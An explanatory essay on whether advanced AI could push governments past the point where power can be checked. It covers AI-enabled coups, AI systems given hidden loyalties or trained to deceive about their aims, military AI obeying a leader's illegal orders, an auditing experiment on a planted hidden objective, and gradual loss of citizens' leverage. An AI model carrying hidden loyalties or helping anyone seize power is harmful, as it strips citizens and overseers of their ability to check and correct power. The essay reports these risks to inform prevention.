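# Whether Advanced AI Could Push Governments Past the Point Where Power Can Be Checked

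## What a point of no return in government would be

A government passes a point of no return when courts, voters, officials and citizens can no longer restrain or remove the people in power. Some AI researchers think AI could bring this about. Presidents, generals and company heads need other people to fight, administer, produce and pay taxes, and these researchers reason that AI doing the same work might not refuse orders as people can. Other researchers expect institutions to absorb the change, or expect rulers to keep depending on people for a long time.

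### What restrains rulers

Political scientists call the more formal restraints accountability. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, define it as de facto constraints on a government's use of power, meaning that the government has to justify what it does and somebody can punish it. They sort these constraints by direction. Vertical accountability comes from citizens below, through elections and parties. Horizontal accountability comes from courts, legislatures and bodies such as ombudsmen, which sit alongside the government. Diagonal accountability comes from the press and civil society, outside the state. A newspaper cannot dismiss a minister it exposes, so diagonal accountability works only if voters, judges or legislators act on what they read.

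Lührmann and colleagues measured de facto restraints, mainly from expert judgments of how institutions behaved in practice, which the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) collected for 177 polities between 1900 and 2016. The restraints tend to rise and fall together, but they can diverge. In South Africa, oversight within the state began to improve in 1984, the press and civil society gained ground only from 1990, and vertical accountability rose after the 1994 elections. In 2016, Iran had fairly strong oversight bodies but little accountability overall, while Bangladesh had weak oversight bodies but a civil society that kept the country's diagonal score close to the world average.

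Some checks on government are informal. No law gives an army a vote on who governs, but a ruler is in serious trouble if the soldiers refuse to leave their barracks. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have relied on a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might mount a challenge. Ordinary people have also had leverage through their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with the law. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that governments benefit when people are healthier and happier, because such people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. Anyone attempting a very large project has also had to persuade many people that it is at least tolerable. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan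 Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million.

Formal checks depend on informal ones. A court's ruling against a president has no effect until clerks, police and officers act on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not run without human participation. That "only" is contestable, since plenty of officials obey courts because they think they should. But their sense of duty is also a check, and it would disappear if AI replaced them. On this view, a constitution could keep its exact wording but lose its force.

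Democratic backsliding is the usual term for office-holders weakening the formal checks on power. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, defines it as the state-led debilitation or elimination of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Bermeo found that since the Cold War, open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer, while leaders more often enlarged their own powers step by step or tilted elections well before the vote. Bermeo judged this newer mix easier to reverse than the old one. Backsliding is therefore a process that a country can reverse. Institutional breakdown is a condition that a country might reach, in which courts, parliaments and agencies no longer constrain those in power or no longer do their jobs, whether or not they still exist on paper.

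### Fast, discontinuous, irreversible

The idea of a point of no return draws on the mathematics of systems with more than one stable state. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of a report on tipping points in nature and society, explains it with the example of a person tipping back on a chair. The chair rocks forward again after a small push, but a large push puts the person on the floor, which is just as stable a position. Between the two is a balance point, where the slightest nudge determines whether the chair rocks forward or falls back.

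If the sitter gets up and someone hangs shopping bags on the back of the chair one at a time, each bag makes the chair easier to knock over, though nothing visible happens at first. Eventually one more bag, no heavier than the others, tips the chair over because it can no longer rest upright. This is a bifurcation, the point at which a change in some condition (here, the weight on the back) makes a stable state appear, vanish or lose its stability. Taking that bag off leaves the chair on the floor. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing the change that caused a shift does not undo the shift. Conditions have to go back much further, or someone has to lift the chair.

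For a government, the condition might be the share of an army's or a tax office's work that machines can do, and the two stable states might be a government under restraint and a government without it. Testing whether governments behave like this requires formal models and historical data. In *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) find that countries in the V-Dem data move intermittently among sparse and shifting basins of stability, which is at least somewhat similar to a system with two stable states.

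People who invoke tipping points often combine three separate claims: that the change is fast, that it is discontinuous and that it is irreversible. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, defines abrupt change as change substantially faster than the typical rate in the system's history. A change is discontinuous when a small further change in conditions produces a large change in the result. It is irreversible when the system cannot return to its earlier state. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) includes only the disproportion between cause and effect in its generic definition, and treats abruptness and irreversibility as extras that are often added.

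The natural sciences offer many cases where one claim about a tipping point holds and another fails. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues note in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* that an ice sheet can pass a threshold and then take millennia to collapse, so the change is discontinuous but slow by human standards. According to Hastings and colleagues, quick action can still rescue a coral reef that has already tipped and is on its way to a different state. Water can stay liquid below 0°C, while ice melts at exactly 0°C, so the threshold depends on the direction of change. This effect, called hysteresis, nearly disappears if the water has an ice crystal to freeze around. Smartphones spread gradually, but society cannot easily give them up. Abrams and colleagues find network effects and lock-in in their spread, but no sharp threshold.

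In politics, too, the speed of a change doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A parliament can vote a government emergency powers in an afternoon and let them lapse after ninety days. Gradual disempowerment would be much slower, with people losing influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarizes the one described by Kulveit and colleagues as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly cease to serve human interests. Whether or not this ever happens, the claim is coherent, because a slow change can still be permanent.

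Speed and discontinuity are connected in one way. Some systems tip because conditions change too quickly, at a level they could have reached safely with more time. Lenton and colleagues cite some blackouts as an example. Grid controllers meet rising demand by switching on power stations, and if demand climbs faster than they expect, the power fails. If legislatures and courts resemble grid controllers, the pace of AI progress matters as well as its extent.

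Irreversibility comes in degrees, so Abrams and colleagues prefer the word "persistence". A collapsed ice sheet is, for human purposes, gone permanently. A lake that has turned green with algae can clear again, but typically only after people cut the flow of nutrients far below the level at which it turned. A failed power grid works again once crews repair it. Most dictatorships in history look more like the lake or the grid than the ice sheet. Anyone who argues that AI would make a dictatorship permanent is claiming that it would be like the ice sheet, and evidence that dictatorships are hard to remove does not establish that.

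### Four outcomes that go by the name of breakdown

The most straightforward outcome is a seizure of power. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group takes control illegitimately, using AI systems to do work that once needed many human supporters. If the group's leader already holds office lawfully, this is a self-coup, though Hadshar concedes that the line between a self-coup and advanced backsliding is blurry. A seizure happens at an identifiable time, but it may later fail. Capturing one government would also leave much outside the group's control, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

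Elections are hollow when voting continues and the count is honest but the result decides very little. Hadshar suggests several routes to this. AI companies might supply most of a government's revenue, which would remove its selfish reason to look after citizens. Technology might also move so fast that an election every few years comes too late to steer it, while lobbying and misinformation distort the influence voters still have. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar described a rich America where contented voters elect whoever offers the best material benefits, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. An observer who looked only for cancelled elections or a military coup would miss this loss of control.

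A state can also break down because it has too much to do. Courts, agencies and election offices process claims, filings, complaints and votes at a human pace, and AI can produce such material much faster. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, wrote that one way people could misuse AI is to overwhelm electoral processes. They also expected AI to help officials make better use of data and to give citizens accurate information about their rights, so the state's capacity might grow along with its workload. The danger of overload is that nobody can exercise power properly, even if nobody has gained more of it, so it is odd that the debate so often groups it with dictatorship.

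Permanent rule by a few is distinguished by lock-in, meaning that the rulers' power or values become extremely hard to change for a very long time. This happens because the things that ended earlier regimes (death, revolt, foreign rivals) no longer have that effect. Such rule could follow a coup or grow out of hollow elections, and a population exhausted by a failing state might conceivably even welcome it.

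### Power concentration

Power concentration ordinarily means a rise in the share of important decisions that a small group can make without others' consent. It exists everywhere, in varying degrees. Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. In their definition, extreme AI-driven power concentration requires three things: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched as "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

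A company or country can acquire power through better access to the best AI models than others have. It might gain that access gradually, through a sudden burst of AI-driven research, or all at once by hacking or seizing someone else's systems. A second route is control of hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Even shares this large do not in themselves give a company political power, such as the ability to pass laws. A third route is being better placed to exploit AI that others also have, as when a government combines it with an existing security apparatus.

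Disempowerment, the second part, may be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Entrenchment depends partly on whether the informal checks still work. Stead and Hobbs list five things that could entrench power: a leader who no longer needs a ruling coalition, a population whose labour and military service no longer matter much, a lead in AI that rivals cannot close, values fixed in AI systems that outlast the people who chose them, and a society that cannot function without the technology.

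The framework is useful mainly because it excludes cases such as a company that grows enormously rich from AI but leaves everyone else's rights alone, or a brutal regime that falls after six years. It has two drawbacks. The definition requires irreversibility, so nobody could say with confidence in the second year of a new political order whether the term applied. Stead and Hobbs also mean the disempowerment of most people in the world, so a single country could pass its own point of no return without meeting their threshold.

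### Where the disagreement lies

All of this depends on how much human work AI can replace. As of December 2026, AI agents regularly complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They do not yet do most of the work that economies, governments and armies need people for.

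There are four views on whether advanced AI could push governments past the point where power can be checked. The first is that a small group could seize power suddenly, using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose consent a coup used to require. The second is that citizens could gradually lose their leverage as states and companies come to need their work and taxes less. The third is that the volume and speed of AI-driven activity will overwhelm institutions that run at a human pace. The fourth is that institutions will continue to check power, because AI may prove less powerful or more widely spread than the pessimists assume, and because the many people who stand to lose will fight to keep what they have.

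People who disagree about whether AI could push governments past a point of no return differ on five questions. Is there a threshold beyond which power can no longer be checked, or do checks only weaken gradually? How quickly have democracies broken down in the past, and how often have they recovered? How has AI measurably changed surveillance and persuasion so far? Who gets their way when governments, AI companies and voters openly conflict? Could a group that had concentrated power keep it?

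## The case that a small group could seize power suddenly

So far, anyone seizing a government by force has needed other people's cooperation. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of soldiers, civil servants and ordinary employees could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup without winning anyone over. They argue that this could happen in an established democracy.

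### Coups as coordination among soldiers

A very small group can carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Groups this small win because the rest of the army does not step in, so coups have depended on a great many people doing nothing to stop them.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains the inaction as a coordination problem. Most officers want to avoid firing on fellow soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to do what they expect the others to do. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, for instance by capturing a broadcasting station and announcing that the old government has gone. If officers believe the announcement, they stand aside and the coup succeeds, but if they doubt it,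 they stay with the government for the same reasons.

This also helps explain why mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter has to assume that the first officer they approach will report them. Coups have been common elsewhere, with more than 200 succeeding between 1950 and 2010. They tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy.

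AI could help a plotter both by replacing the 60 troops and by keeping everyone else in barracks. One of the report's scenarios works just as Singh would predict. Officers all consult the same AI adviser, and it tells them at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour such AI could supply by dividing a company's computing power by the amount one AI worker would need. The largest AI company might have about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computation as efficiently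 as a brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies, each working nearly five times the hours of an American employee.

The range matters because the authors also say this workforce could put far more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, across all fields. At the bottom of the range, the company would have the equivalent of 5 million workers, which is a huge number for one field but not an overwhelming one. The authors think the top of the range is more plausible, and much of the case for alarm in their report depends on their being right.

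They name three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. A leader has to earn human officials' loyalty and can lose it, and officials sometimes refuse orders. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, which they cite, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Nixon found a third official to do it, but the refusals alerted the country that something was badly wrong, a warning it would not have had if an AI system had simply complied.

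An army or a ministry could come to run on machines that answer to one person, even though Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that there will be pressure for AI to follow the law, especially in the armed forces. A head of state is often the formal commander of the military and has a respectable reason to ask that its systems obey orders. In a war scare, officials may deploy the systems before settling the details, which are also hard to get right. In one of the report's scenarios, developers train combat robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots will carry out some of the leader's illegal orders.

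Hidden loyalties are the second risk factor. An AI system might appear to serve an institution while really working for someone else. The authors worry most about the heads of AI companies, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors and a loyalty planted in one generation might carry over to the next. They say that in 2025 AI could already be trained to deceive people about its aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. They add that planting it unnoticed in a prominent system would have been very difficult. Too many engineers would have had to take part or ignore it, though this protection weakens as AI replaces them.

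Whether inspectors could keep up is an open question. Detection is not necessarily harder than concealment. In an auditing experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, researchers planted a hidden objective in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. The danger therefore depends partly on what auditors are allowed to see. It also depends on their tools, since the company under inspection may have much better AI than the inspectors do.

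The third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have far stronger AI systems than everyone else. This could happen even if no one had put AI into the army or the civil service. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, a government could merge their work into one national project, or the first company to automate AI research could gain a large lead over the rest. Executives or senior officials in the leading project could demand unrestricted use for themselves on security grounds while limiting everyone else's. Once AI does the research, the company no longer has to give a large staff access to its best models.

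Davidson and colleagues also list reasons to expect less concentration. The number of groups training models near the frontier rose from four in the two decades to 2020 to more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year, so developers who are behind can catch up with less of it, and thieves may steal the best models. They judge these forces weaker than those pushing toward concentration, but their forecast for the industry could easily be wrong.

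The risk factors reinforce one another. A company head with openly loyal AI researchers could use them to build hidden loyalties into other AI systems, and a president with exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Through the armed forces, or through the law

Three of the report's four military routes require an army that has already automated much of its fighting. In one, the army has adopted a command structure that puts one person's orders first. In another, its systems are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. In the third, a group with much better hacking tools than anyone else breaks into many of the systems at once, disabling some and commanding the rest. The army would not have to be fully automated, since a few battalions have often been enough to seize power.

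The fourth route is to build a new force quickly and in secret. Today a private army would need thousands of workers over several years, and the state would notice. The report describes a scenario in which a company first grows into an industrial giant legally, with its own factories and robots, and turns them to making weapons only when the government tries to break it up. The report considers it riskier and less plausible for a company head to start building weapons directly. Even the indirect route would be difficult, because factories need land, power and materials, and a government that has begun an antitrust case is already watching the company.

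A leader could also take power through democratic backsliding, which would not require robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them fully, including selectively against opponents. AI could replace the officials in bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems could also use them to help with campaigning, propaganda and finding loopholes in the constitution. In the report's scenario, the head of state wins landslides, prosecutes rivals, invokes emergency powers after staging a cyberattack and eventually dissolves the legislature. This route requires the least capable technology, but it is also the slowest. Opponents could resist through elections and court cases along the way, unless the leader had already made those ineffective.

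### Six hours in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president attempted a self-coup, in which a leader already in office tries to remove the checks on his own power. The attempt did not involve AI, but it is a useful example because we know a lot about who did what and when.

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27. He aimed to shut down the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, and to rule by decree. The constitution requires a president to end martial law if more than half of the Assembly's 300 members vote for it, so the plan depended on preventing that vote. Yoon ordered two lieutenant generals, Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command and Kwak Jong-geun of the Special Warfare Command, to seize the building. Police closed the gates, but members climbed the fence to get in. Special forces landed by helicopter shortly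 before midnight and broke in through windows at about 00:30. At around 01:00, with soldiers inside the building, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it at 04:30.

The vote came only about two and a half hours after the declaration, so small delays mattered a great deal. The helicopters needed clearance to enter restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the Capital Defense Command, repeatedly withheld it because nobody would tell him what the flights were for, and army headquarters took roughly forty minutes to get them moving. Without that delay, the troops would have landed soon after 23:00, when far fewer members were inside. An automated clearance system might also have rejected an incomplete request, but it would have approved the flights in seconds if its designers had given the president's orders priority over the paperwork.

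Kwak later testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside. Yoon disputed this account. Yoon had some reason to count on Kwak, since his administration had made him a lieutenant general after earlier ones had refused him promotion three times. But Kwak did not carry out the order. This is the clearest point at which a machine loyal to one leader would have acted differently. Combat robots trained to put the commander-in-chief first would have gone through the doors, and the parliamentary aides who had piled furniture against the doors could hardly have stopped the robots. Robots trained never to use force against a legislature would have stopped at least as early as Kwak did.

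Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that Lee ordered him to have lawmakers dragged out. Cho told the reinforcements on their way to wait at a bridge over the Han River. Stalling like this may be the hardest behaviour to reproduce in a machine, because an engineer who found a military system slow to carry out a valid order would treat the delay as a fault and fix it.

The plan also called for arrests. The first deputy director of the National Intelligence Service testified that the head of military counter-intelligence read him a list of politicians to locate, and that he did not help. A surveillance system with access to phone records and street cameras could have located them in minutes, unless a specific rule prevented it.

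Human restraint that night was real but patchy. The police closed the gates, the generals sent their troops, and most refusals came after the operation had begun. An AI force that put the constitution above the president might have refused at 22:30 and prevented the next six hours. But its designers would have had to decide in advance how it should judge a president's declaration of martial law, which South Korea's constitution allows in some circumstances. The Constitutional Court did not rule Yoon's declaration unlawful until 4 April 2025, and The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict, begins with whether judges could review the declaration at all. The court also credited the Assembly's success to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Those soldiers were uneasy and slowed down without needing to settle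 the legal question.

Singh's account fits the night well. Yoon had told very few people beforehand, because sounding out colonels would have risked a leak, so the colonels had to decide on the spot while assembly members broadcast themselves climbing the fence to the whole country. AI might remove this difficulty. Davidson and colleagues observe that a plotter who could reliably work out which military AI systems would support a coup would run much less risk in attempting one. The plotter could test the systems repeatedly in private, without the risk that an officer he had approached would tell others.

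The aftermath also depended on people. Members of Yoon's party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, so it failed for lack of a quorum. A week later, 204 legislators voted to impeach him. On 3 January, about 200 of his guards and other personnel turned away the officials who came to arrest him. When police returned on 15 January, most of the guards held back and the arrest went ahead. Automated guards would have acted the same way both times unless someone had changed their instructions.

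The court removed Yoon by eight votes to none. The presidential office lowered its phoenix flag 20 minutes after the decision, according to IConnect Blog's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. The office may have obeyed partly because the country had been through this before. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that this was the third presidential impeachment case since the country became democratic in 1987 and the second to end in removal. A criminal court later sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection.

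### One set of odds

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post on Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what those in control of them intend.

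*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), the forum post that announced the 2025 report, compares a coup with the more familiar fear of AI taking over by itself. In both cases superhuman AI seizes power, either for its own ends or for a small group. Alignment research helps with the first danger, but a plotter would want a perfectly obedient system, so the warning about coups applies even if alignment is solved. The post describes the two risks as comparable in importance and coups as much more neglected.

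Routes involving a head of government make up more than half of the 23 per cent total. nonplus names two routes as the largest. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. They might do this because the leader has legal authority and an army but needs the company's engineers. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The obstacle to these is the company's own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Governments and AI companies have already clashed, though over much smaller stakes.

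These figures rest almost entirely on judgement. nonplus describes them as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges around them. The model keeps the estimates consistent with one another but adds no evidence for them. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because readers can check the comparison of obstacles behind it.

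The 23 per cent figure is conditional on getting both superintelligence and alignment. A reader who thought there was an even chance of getting both would count only 11 or 12 percentage points from it, and would have to add whatever risk remains if either condition fails. The figure also concerns control of the whole human future, and a single government escaping its checks is presumably more likely. The route in which an autocracy pulls ahead, however, need not involve a coup, because its ruler may already be unchecked at home. In that case, other countries lose the ability to hold the ruler back.

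### How far the argument depends on future AI

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors required AI much more advanced than anything available. Progress since then has been uneven. AI now does a large share of the coding at the leading companies, which brings automated AI research closer, and Cotra (2026) reports in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI systems can find a huge range of weaknesses in important software. But no army yet has robots that could search a parliament building and remove its members. The routes that depend on an automated army therefore remain distant even if hacking tools improve, because there is no such army to hack yet. Backsliding with AI help is much nearer, since it consists largely of office work.

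A plotter would also need more capable AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues accept that if many people had these capabilities, different groups could keep each other in check. That is roughly the situation today. Cotra says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but fears this could change quickly. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. The police and the army might then depend on one company's AI for protection, or the company might keep its best system to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military.

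The case depends heavily on how quickly a lead would grow. The report cites Davidson's estimate that there is a 40 per cent chance of better software alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. About three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic for a page, from ChatGPT. But the same estimate implies that software alone would probably produce less progress than that. A company with a smaller lead would face rivals with decent AI and a state that still had its soldiers.

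Competition among AI companies protects much less against a coup by a head of state than against one by a company. A president does not need a better model than anyone else's if the army's AI systems all obey the president, whichever companies supply them. In this respect, a coup by a head of state is more plausible than one by a company, and it would require less capable technology.

### What would lower the risk

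Davidson and colleagues believe that countermeasures could reduce the danger to very low levels if work on them starts early. They want AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant hidden loyalties or get around security. Independent auditors with full access to the models and their training data should check for such loyalties. Security rules should also apply to senior executives, and development should be split among teams so that no one person can tamper with a model unnoticed. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and divide command of it among several officials. Davidson and colleagues caution that using several suppliers may not provide real variety, because the firms may all have used the same AI company's systems to design their products.

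The harder disagreement is over who should have the strongest systems. Cotra would make companies sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage, and would have third parties verify this. But a model that excels at hacking or weapons design is dangerous whoever has it. Davidson and colleagues would share general reasoning and strategic skills widely, with the public if possible, and keep weapons research under government oversight. That would leave the abilities most useful for a coup with the state, whose leader is the most likely culprit by nonplus's figures. Cotra acknowledges that keeping several companies level also has a drawback, because a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems safe.

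A determined leader could also remove the safeguards. The authors reply that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would never try without an easy chance. The last point seems the strongest. The first is weaker than it looks, because a government that can write laws or take over a company could change the contract in other ways.

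Of the proposals, shared command most directly addresses what happened in Seoul. If Yoon had needed Kwak's consent to send machines into the legislature, Kwak could have blocked the order by doing nothing. The report proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Ten soldiers were once enough in Ghana, so the limit would have to be very low, or the forces outside that person's control would have to be ready to fight.

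## The case that citizens could lose their leverage gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could lose control of their governments without anyone plotting a coup. Companies and ministries each decide to adopt AI because it does the work better or more cheaply than people. After enough of these decisions, the people in charge no longer need much from the public.

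### Two ways of keeping institutions in line

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, with some terrible exceptions. People bring this about deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also bring it about without trying, because these systems need their work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect we underrate this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

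Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. Workers spend what they earn, so firms profit by making what workers want. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to the AI's owners, and firms make what those owners want.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work too. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Firms and students may also stop investing in a skill years before a machine has mastered it, because training takes so long to earn back its cost, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machine more attractive. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse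 before automation is complete. If they are right, a few years of rising wages would not be evidence against their theory.

People might stay comfortable as they lose leverage. In the milder outcome the paper describes, their incomes keep growing through shareholdings or state payments, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and ordinary families struggle to afford necessities even though economic growth is strong.

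States also depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, motivated soldiers and taxpayers who would pay without constant force. They add that autocracies in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people and became democracies about two generations later.

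Tax is the clearest example of how AI could reduce citizens' leverage. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises the taxes a pupil will pay over a lifetime by $15,000. Even a finance minister who cared nothing for children would fund it. If AI later does the work that the pupil would have done, the extra tax largely disappears and the schooling loses the state money. The state could earn more by spending the $10,000 on a power line to a data centre. Voters may still insist on the schooling, but the minister would no longer have a financial reason to agree.

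AI could also replace the other things a state gets from its citizens. Replacing soldiers who might refuse an order could weaken citizens' leverage as well as make a coup easier, because a government that can predict and break up protests has less reason to head them off with concessions. If AI drafts statutes and helps judges interpret them, the rules may also grow so complex that a citizen needs another AI system to find out what they are.

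The argument about culture is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as spreading from person to person, so a creed that ruined its followers would tend to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such a creed going without healthy human followers. Their best example is "Sydney", the volatile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, the text entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows how a pattern can spread partly through machines. But they concede that it did little harm, and companies now modify their chatbots to prevent it, so people still controlled whether the pattern survived.

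### Why one system might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems has no built-in tendency to help people. They are responding to the objection that the systems restrain each other, since governments can tax AI companies, voters can punish governments, and public opinion can shame both. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway legislators and public attitudes. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace more of them.

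Attempts to protect citizens can also shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI puts most people out of work and the state supports them from taxes on AI profits. Their incomes are safe, but they depend on the government for nearly everything, and it needs very little from them. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains a say over what citizens read and watch. If reformers respond by giving voters more direct control over the state, manipulating public opinion does more damage.

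The tobacco case also supports the other side, because governments did eventually restrict advertising and smoking did become less acceptable. If connections between systems are neutral, they can spread resistance as well as harm. For Kulveit and colleagues, the outcome depends on incentives, which all point the same way: companies want lower costs, states want an edge over rival states, and individuals want patient tutors and affectionate companions. Their argument is strong to the extent that these incentives agree, and some don't. For example, a politician facing an election in a district where many accountants have been laid off has a strong reason to slow AI adoption.

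### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Countries rich in minerals tend to have poorer citizens and worse government than their wealth would suggest, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." A state funded mainly by income from such resources, rather than by taxes on its people's work, is a rentier state. Drago and Laine define the intelligence curse as powerful actors losing their incentive to invest in people once they have general-purpose AI.

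They think states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. Software engineers got free gourmet meals and on-site laundry because rival employers wanted them, and educated taxpayers get universities for similar reasons. To the objection that parents will always want human teachers, they reply that this is true, but ask who will then have a reason to pay for the school.

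In a democracy, though, voters may well give the government a reason to keep investing in people. Drago and Laine themselves list votes as one of two reasons for a government to care about its citizens, and a government that wants re-election has to care about schools even if they bring in no revenue. They accept much of this, concluding that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Their argument is therefore much stronger for a country that is already an autocracy.

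They also concede that incentives only influence what societies do, and that cultures and institutions are slow to change. But they think incentives prevail over long periods. In one of their examples, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Iron weapons gave rulers a reason to bargain with ordinary men, who could now fight, and the fear is that AI will give rulers less reason to bargain with ordinary people.

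### Elections that decide little, and an elite that leaves

One possible outcome is the scenario Rose Hadshar described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, a rich America where voters are content and a handful of oligarchs rule. Elections decide little because small groups inside the parties pick the candidates, relying more and more on big technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates who approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so everyone depends on what the state gives them.

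Voters may be free on election day and still change nothing important if someone else has filtered the options they can choose from. Hadshar describes the underlying loss in terms of labour, which is an unusual asset because nobody can confiscate it. A dictator can jail a worker but can't take the worker's skill and use it. Money is also hard to turn into work at present, because a billionaire has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations are hard to run. With AI, a billionaire could buy more copies of an AI system, so wealth would turn into power much faster. Hadshar would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level.

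*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), by an Oxford economist, explores a bleaker version of this case, in which human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this "a tail risk", meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. The essay is useful because it follows the mechanism to its end, but it is not a forecast.

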